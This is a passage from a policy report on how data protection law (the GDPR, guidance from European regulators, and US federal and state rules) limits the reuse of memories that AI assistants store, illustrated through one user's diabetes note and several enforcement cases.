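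Software updates are a subtler weakness. Apple could publish a new version that saved requests, and phones would accept it because it would be in the log. The log would let researchers who inspect the code see the change, but it would not prevent it. This is still considerably better than an ordinary server, where a provider can start keeping data without anyone outside noticing. The change would also affect only later requests, because the old version kept nothing that the new one could read.

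A court that ordered Apple to hand over last month's requests would get nothing from these servers. It might instead order Apple to change the software, which is a much more conspicuous demand than a warrant for stored chats. The servers' design does not protect the original letter from Ruth's clinic, which is still in her mailbox at Google. If the assistant orders her groceries, the supermarket also gets the list.

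### Abuse that nobody can see

A provider that cannot read conversations cannot review them for threats. OpenAI's referrals to police, for example, depend on staff reading flagged chats. Software inside an attested server could still detect a plan to hurt someone and refuse to help. It would need a reporting channel to pass the conversation to a person, and whoever controlled the software could later expand what it reported.

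Messaging services with the same problem rely partly on recipients to report abusive messages, since recipients have readable copies. That does not work when the only other party is a chatbot. Ruth's meal planner probably loses little by being unreadable to its provider, since few people would use it to plan violence. The loss matters more for a general assistant. Its provider could reasonably keep health memories where it cannot read them and still screen open-ended conversations, provided it tells users which data it can read.

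## What data protection law requires and how it is enforced

Most providers can read the memories they store, and they choose which purposes their software enforces. Data protection law limits that choice, whether or not a provider has built technical controls. But a legal limit works only if somebody notices a violation and acts on it.

### The compatibility test applied to one note

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose. An organisation has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The list is not exhaustive and does not assign weights to the factors. The test does not apply if the person has consented to the new use or a suitable law authorises it.

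Suppose Ruth mentioned her diabetes only to plan her dinners, and the provider has not asked for her consent to anything else. The table applies the factors to three later uses of the note. The last row is a judgement about the test's probable result.

| Factor | Booking a restaurant | Choosing an ad for glucose monitors | Writing to her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to planning dinners | Close | Weak, since the ad serves the seller and the provider | Weak, unless the message is about meals |
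| Context | She would expect an assistant to consider her diet | She asked for help and got a sales pitch | She told an assistant, not her employer |
| Nature of the data | Health | Health | Health |
| Consequences | The restaurant may learn of her condition | The provider profiles her by illness, and anyone near her screen may see the ad | It could affect her job, and she cannot take it back |
| Possible safeguards | Ask for low-sugar dishes without giving the reason | Keep her identity from the advertiser | Show her the draft before sending it |
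| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible | Incompatible if the assistant adds the diagnosis unasked |

The booking is the easiest case, particularly if the assistant checks menus online and tells the restaurant nothing. The advertisement fails on nearly every factor. Hiding Ruth's name from the advertiser is a safeguard, but the provider is still using her illness to sell her something.

Whether the work email can mention Ruth's diabetes depends on the details of her request. She has arguably asked for this if she tells the assistant to explain to her manager why she needs regular meal breaks, but not if she tells it to move a meeting. Nobody at the provider can weigh five factors before each of the millions of messages its agents write, so the provider has to build general rules into the product in advance. When an agent misjudges a single sentence, a regulator might find it easier to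 show that the provider disclosed more data than the task needed, or failed to keep the data confidential, than to show that it used the data for a different purpose.

### Consent and health data

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A user who asks an AI agent for five cheap dinners has not thereby consented to the use of their data for advertising.

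Article 9 of the GDPR also bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Companies can often justify using ordinary data because they need it to perform a contract or have a legitimate interest in it, but neither reason is among the exceptions. The provider of a general assistant will therefore usually need Ruth's explicit consent to save the note at all, even if every later use is compatible with planning dinners.

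The EU's Court of Justice interprets these protected categories broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials who had to publish their partners' names, it held that the protection covers facts from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. In a 2024 case, *Lindenapotheke*, it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if the medicines need no prescription. So a note that Ruth needs low-sugar dinners is probably health data too, even if the provider leaves out the word "diabetes".

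Explicit consent is also harder to obtain than it looks. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the report on agents by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that people need a genuine choice. One way to give them that choice is to make a service work properly without sensitive data and become more personal if the user allows its use. Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics seems to work this way. A health note that ChatGPT writes without being asked is harder to justify, because Ruth never confirmed that she wanted it saved.

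If the assistant saves the news of her sister's miscarriage from Ruth's mailbox, Ruth herself breaks no rule, since the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. That exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the assistant. Ruth cannot consent for her sister, and no other Article 9 exception obviously covers the company, so the safest course is not to save the news.

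### Who is responsible when an agent chooses its sources

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. When Ruth uses an assistant at home, the provider designs the memory and decides what it is for, and so is probably the controller of the stored notes. When her employer buys the same assistant, the employer is normally the controller and the provider its processor.

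An agent complicates this because it may choose which websites, databases and other services to use. The ICO states that organisations are still responsible for the agents they deploy. It adds that even when organisations cannot fully control an agent's behaviour, they control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. On this view, an employer that lets an agent search anywhere has made a very permissive choice about sources.

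The services that an agent contacts have different roles under data protection law. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives several examples. If an agent looks up opening hours without revealing whom it is working for, the website has no data protection role. If the agent sends personal data to an outside language model that does part of the task, the model's operator is a processor. If a hospital's agent sends a patient's bill to an insurer, the insurer is a controller in its own right.

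The GDPR requires a controller to have a contract with each of its processors. An agent that picks a new translation service halfway through a task could therefore bring in a processor with which the controller has no contract. An agent might also click "accept" on a website and commit its user to a relationship with another controller. The AEPD recommends an approved list of services and some control over any consent an agent gives.

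A workplace provider that uses the employer's data to train its own models becomes a controller for that use under the GDPR, because it has decided the purpose itself. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may be lawful, but expects the employer to check the contract, establish whether the reuse is lawful and consider other suppliers.

### What regulators ask of agents

The Spanish guide describes four layers of memory for an organisation that uses agents. The first holds information for every task, such as company policy. The second holds information for one activity, such as handling complaints, and the third for a single case. The fourth holds the preferences of the employee using the agent. An organisation could keep all four in one store and let the agent select what it needs, or it could separate the store by activity, case and user. The guide calls for separation at least between activities,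 though it does not require full separation everywhere. For example, a password supplied for one purpose should not be available to the agent when a different task requires one.

The AEPD also points out that an agent's activity logs are a second memory. If one language model serves a company's payroll, recruitment and customer service, its logs collect personal data from all three, and somebody could later use those logs to adjust the model. The guide suggests that shared components should record only the source and type of each request. Each activity can then keep a fuller log under its own rules.

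Splitting a task into steps can further limit the data each step uses. The step that checks an email's grammar does not need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but does not need to analyse the text. The guide also questions whether an agent that answers complaints should remember past customers by name to answer the next one better. These are practical ways to apply purpose limitation within a single system, but the guide covers organisations and excludes people's use of agents at home, so it applies more directly to Ruth's office calendar than to her dinner plans.

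The ICO, the British regulator, sees a risk that organisations will define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and asks for a specific purpose at each stage of development and use. It also tells them not to give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Many of the companies and experts it consulted wanted people to choose in advance what an agent can access for a given purpose, while others argued that agents work better and learn more when they start with wide access. A mailbox connector with permission to read everything is an example of the second approach.

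The ICO is also concerned that an agent with a harmless goal may infer sensitive information about someone, such as an illness, and act on it. Organisations are supposed to check beforehand whether their agent could do this and, if so, either meet the conditions for using sensitive data or restrict the agent's ability to infer it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, explains in its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) how to apply Convention 108+, the updated version of its data protection treaty, to systems built on language models. The draft argues that purpose limitation should cover what a system infers and predicts about people as well as what it collects, because memory and continuous optimisation can turn data shared in one setting into a lasting profile. It also states that a risk assessment does not make a use acceptable,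 and that an organisation should redesign or abandon the use if the assessment finds a risk that no safeguard can reduce enough.

The Council of Europe acknowledges that protections can conflict and gives the example of an AI companion whose provider can monitor users' safety only by reading their conversations. It offers no formula for resolving such conflicts, but says that technical feasibility and economic efficiency should not be the only deciding factors.

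The three documents differ in status from the law they interpret.

| Document | Binding? | Main request about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, and the UK's version of it | Yes | Do not use data for incompatible purposes |
| AEPD guide, February 2026 | No, but it shows how the Spanish regulator reads the GDPR | Separate memory by activity, case and user |
| ICO report | No; the regulator is preparing a code of practice on AI | Set a specific purpose for each stage |
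| Council of Europe guidelines, May 2026 | No, and still a draft in May | Apply purpose limits to inferences too |

If data leaked between two tasks, a company that had ignored the Spanish guide would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, although ignoring the guide would not in itself break the law.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament must agree its own position before final negotiations can begin. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible for the file. *Ranking*, by the privacy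 campaign group noyb, counts more than 1,000 changes that members have proposed to the privacy provisions. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split in the largest political group. The existing purpose limitation rules remain in force for now.

The part of the package closest to purpose limitation concerns scientific research. Under the GDPR, research with proper safeguards is already not considered an incompatible purpose. A compromise text from April, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would make clear that an organisation can reuse data for research without a compatibility test. If training a commercial model counted as research, a provider could use this exemption to train on years of old chats. The April definition of research would make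 that difficult, because it requires independence, a contribution to the public interest, and results that others can verify.

The April text would also allow AI developers to process sensitive data if this is "incidental and residual", meaning they did not set out to use such data but some remained. A remark about diabetes in one of millions of chats used for training might qualify, but Ruth's saved note presumably would not, since the memory feature stores it deliberately. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the October position still includes safeguards under which developers could train on sensitive data. The October position also keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

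The Commission had also proposed an article confirming that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of their legitimate interests. The April text dropped it, partly because data protection authorities already accept this and partly because the GDPR is not supposed to single out one technology. White reports that the October position adds clarifications on the lawful ground for AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the governments' position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. Even with a lawful ground for training, a provider that collected Ruth's data to plan dinners would still have to show that training is a compatible purpose, unless it told her about training from the start or a new exemption applied.

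### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can therefore hold companies to the purposes they state, but the deception rule does not stop them from stating broad ones. For example, a provider that clearly told new users it would choose ads based on their health would not be deceiving them.

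Changing the policy after collecting the data is riskier. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to permit this for data it already held. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly amending their terms to allow training on customers' data might also be unfair or deceptive. The same reasoning could protect the chats Ruth typed before her provider introduced ads, if the earlier policy ruled out using them for advertising.

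California's rule is closer to the European one. The California Consumer Privacy Act limits larger businesses to uses of data that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The test in the state's regulations is what the consumer would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the type of data, how the business collected it and how clearly the business explained the purpose. These factors resemble the GDPR's. A business needs consent for any use outside these limits.

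California's attorney general used this rule in July 2025 against the health website Healthline, which agreed to pay $1.55 million. Healthline had shared the titles of articles people read with advertising companies, including titles suggesting that the reader had just received a diagnosis. The state argued that readers would not expect this sharing, whatever the privacy policy disclosed. The argument would be stronger if a company used Ruth's diabetes note to choose an ad and revealed her diabetes in the process, because an assistant's memory of an illness is more direct evidence than a reading history.

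Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes further for health data. It requires consent to collect such data unless the company needs it to provide something the consumer has asked for. The act also covers inferences about health and lets consumers sue. Planning low-sugar dinners would fall within Ruth's request, but advertising would need separate permission. How strongly American law limits the purposes her data can be used for therefore depends heavily on which state she lives in.

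### Four cases about reused data

Courts and regulators have handled several disputes in which a company used data for something other than its original purpose. The table lists four.

| Case | Reuse in dispute | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Twitter | Contact details given for security, used to target ads | $150 million penalty | Nine years from the start of the practice |
| *Digi*, Hungary | Customer records copied into a test database | Fine of 100 million forints; EU court allowed copying but not long storage | Four and a half years from the copying to the EU ruling |
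| *Schrems v Meta* | Data from on and off Facebook, used for ads | Limits on ad use; €500 in damages | Eleven years from the first lawsuit |
| Italy and OpenAI | Personal data used to train ChatGPT | €15 million fine, later annulled | Three years from the first order to the annulment |

From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked people for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied one. Twitter also used these details to match people to lists of phone numbers and email addresses that advertisers uploaded. The FTC and the Justice Department announced a $150 million penalty for this in May 2022.

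The FTC could seek that penalty largely because Twitter was already under a 2011 order that barred it from misleading people about privacy. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. The penalty was just over a dollar per person affected, and about 5% of Twitter's advertising revenue for 2019 alone. A company considering a similar reuse might have found that affordable. ChatGPT's advertisers can upload such lists too, and whether matching them would deceive anyone depends on what OpenAI told users when it collected their details.

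The *Digi* case shows that European law allows some new uses of personal data. In April 2018, after a server fault, the Hungarian internet and television company Digi copied the records of a large share of its customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy. About 17 months later, an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi, which challenged the decision in court.

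In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Digi's copying of customer data to run tests and fix errors could be compatible with the original purpose of supplying a subscription. The court required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and found that customers would expect a company to repair faults in the service they pay for. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. By this reasoning, a provider could probably use some of Ruth's chats to find out why her menus were wrong. It would have more trouble arguing that training its next model, or keeping the chats for years in case they proved useful, was as closely linked to planning her dinners.

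Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook showed him ads aimed at gay people although he had never put his sexual orientation on his profile. He had, however, mentioned it at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that this remark did not entitle Meta to personalise ads using other information about his orientation gathered from outside websites and apps. It also held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, "without restriction as to time" and without distinguishing between types of data.

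The second part of the ruling in *Schrems v Meta* rests on data minimisation, the rule that organisations should use only the data they need, so it applies even where a company has consent for ads. This part matters for memory because an assistant collects many types of data over a long time. A provider that wanted to use chats and memories to choose ads in Europe would have to limit how old the data could be and leave some kinds out. Austria's Supreme Court gave its final judgment in the case in late 2025.

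In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer information, age checks and a way for users to object to training on their data. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. Among other breaches, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

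OpenAI changed its product within a month when it risked losing a market, whereas the fine took 21 months to arrive and was later overturned. This suggests that a regulator's power to stop a use temporarily may matter more than its power to punish one later. The GDPR allows larger fines than the modest ones in these cases: up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its basic principles. Most complaints about OpenAI from across the EU now go first to the Irish regulator because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin, so a single authority's workload and priorities can affect how quickly anyone examines a new use of Europeans' memories.

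These four cases are too few and too different to show how often regulators catch improper reuse, but they suggest how it comes to light. A hacker found Digi's forgotten copy, Twitter disclosed its own practice in 2019, and Schrems noticed the ads. If an agent used a memory about a user's health to rank products, without showing a revealing ad, the user might see no sign of it.

### Whether purpose limitation suits open-ended analysis

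Some scholars think the difficulty lies in the rule itself. Tal Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible: The GDPR in the Age of Big Data*, argues that purpose limitation conflicts with large-scale data analysis. Analysts often find valuable patterns that neither they nor the people concerned imagined when the data was collected. A company that has to state its purposes at the start must either guess what it will discover or go back to everyone for permission, which can be expensive or impossible.

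The GDPR relaxes purpose limitation for statistics, but Zarsky doubts that this solves the problem. The exemption assumes that the results are aggregates and that nobody uses them to make decisions about particular people, whereas companies often want the analysis so that they can treat individuals differently. He predicts that companies will either ignore purpose limitation, making it irrelevant, or obey it and do less useful work, which would slow innovation in Europe without necessarily giving Europeans more privacy.

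He has a similar objection to the special rules for sensitive data. If analysts can infer illness from shopping, almost any data may turn out to be health data, and the category no longer separates sensitive data from the rest. The Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9 strengthens this objection, because a provider that took the case law literally might have to treat most of Ruth's food preferences as health data.

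The Article 29 Working Party had already offered one reply in its 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, which distinguished between looking for general trends and using the results on individuals. An organisation looking for trends can keep its analysts apart from anyone who makes decisions about the people in the data, and the reuse may well be compatible with the original purpose. If it uses the results to make decisions about individuals, such as which ads or prices they see, it will almost always need their consent. Zarsky's best examples of unexpected discovery, such as a link between two medicines and a side effect, mostly involve general trends.

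Michèle Finck and Asia Biega (2021) defend the rule more directly in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, arguing that companies can apply both principles to personalisation and profiling, though this takes technical work and clearer guidance from regulators. Research on recommendation systems partly supports them, because a system often performs nearly as well with much less data about each person. If so, part of the loss that Zarsky attributes to the rule is data that companies did not need.

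In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*, Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier (2024) think purpose limitation should also cover trained models, because a model can be put to a new use after its training data has been deleted or made anonymous. For example, an insurer or employer could screen applicants with a model that researchers trained on patients' records to detect depression, even if the applicants were never in the study. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require developers to fix a model's purpose when they train it and to keep to that purpose. This would close a gap, but it suits a diagnostic model much better than a general language model, whose developers intend it to have no single purpose.

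Zarsky's objection applies only partly to a personal assistant. The provider cannot list every request that Ruth will make over the next year, but the purpose of each request is clear when she makes it. An assistant could therefore decide what data to use one task at a time, similar to how the short-lived certificates described earlier work. His argument is stronger against limits on what the provider does for its own purposes, such as searching millions of memories for patterns nobody had thought of. The Working Party's distinction still works reasonably well for those uses. It separates finding a general trend, such as many diabetics asking for quick dinners on weekdays, from using that finding to decide what to sell Ruth.

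His prediction that the rule would become irrelevant also looks too strong. OpenAI, Meta and Google have each held back in Europe some reuse of AI conversations or memories that they introduced elsewhere. This does not prove that purpose limitation was the reason, since the companies had other European rules to consider. But European users have kept some limits on this reuse that American users of the same products have not, though they have also lost some features.

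### How legislatures authorise new uses

Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows a national or EU law to authorise a reuse of data that fails the compatibility test, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims in Article 23. These aims include national security, the prevention and prosecution of crime, public health, taxation, the rights of other people and the enforcement of civil claims. Article 23 also allows laws to restrict some data protection rights for the same aims, such as people's right to learn who has used their data.

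Such a restriction has to respect the essence of fundamental rights. Where relevant, the law must specify the purposes, the kinds of data, the organisations involved, how long they may keep the data and the safeguards against abuse. A minister's instruction would not normally be enough. These requirements address the weakness that let London's mayor open traffic cameras to ordinary policing with a general power, although they cannot guarantee that a legislature will choose narrow terms. (Once police hold the data, a separate EU directive governs what they do with it, and it too allows new purposes if a law authorises them and they are necessary and proportionate.)

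Swedish tax law required Norra Stockholm Bygg, a construction company, to keep an electronic register of who worked on its site and when, for use in tax inspections. A client who disputed the company's bill asked a court to order it to produce the register as evidence of the hours worked. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies to such an order. National law can authorise the new use, but the judge has to weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less data, or data without names, would be enough.

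If newspapers sued an AI provider in a European court and asked for millions of users' chats, the judge would have to do the same weighing for each category of data. The judge might still order disclosure, but would have to consider the users' interests even though they were not parties to the lawsuit.

Britain has made some new uses of personal data easier to authorise. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes that the law treats as compatible with any original purpose, including responding to an emergency, detecting crime, protecting vulnerable people and collecting tax. An organisation that shares data for one of these purposes need not run the usual compatibility test, though it must still show that the sharing is necessary and has a lawful basis. Ministers can add to the list through regulations, which need Parliament's approval but get much less debate than a new Act. Each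 addition would be public and open to challenge, but it would apply immediately to all the data that organisations already hold, including memories that people's assistants saved before anyone proposed the new purpose.
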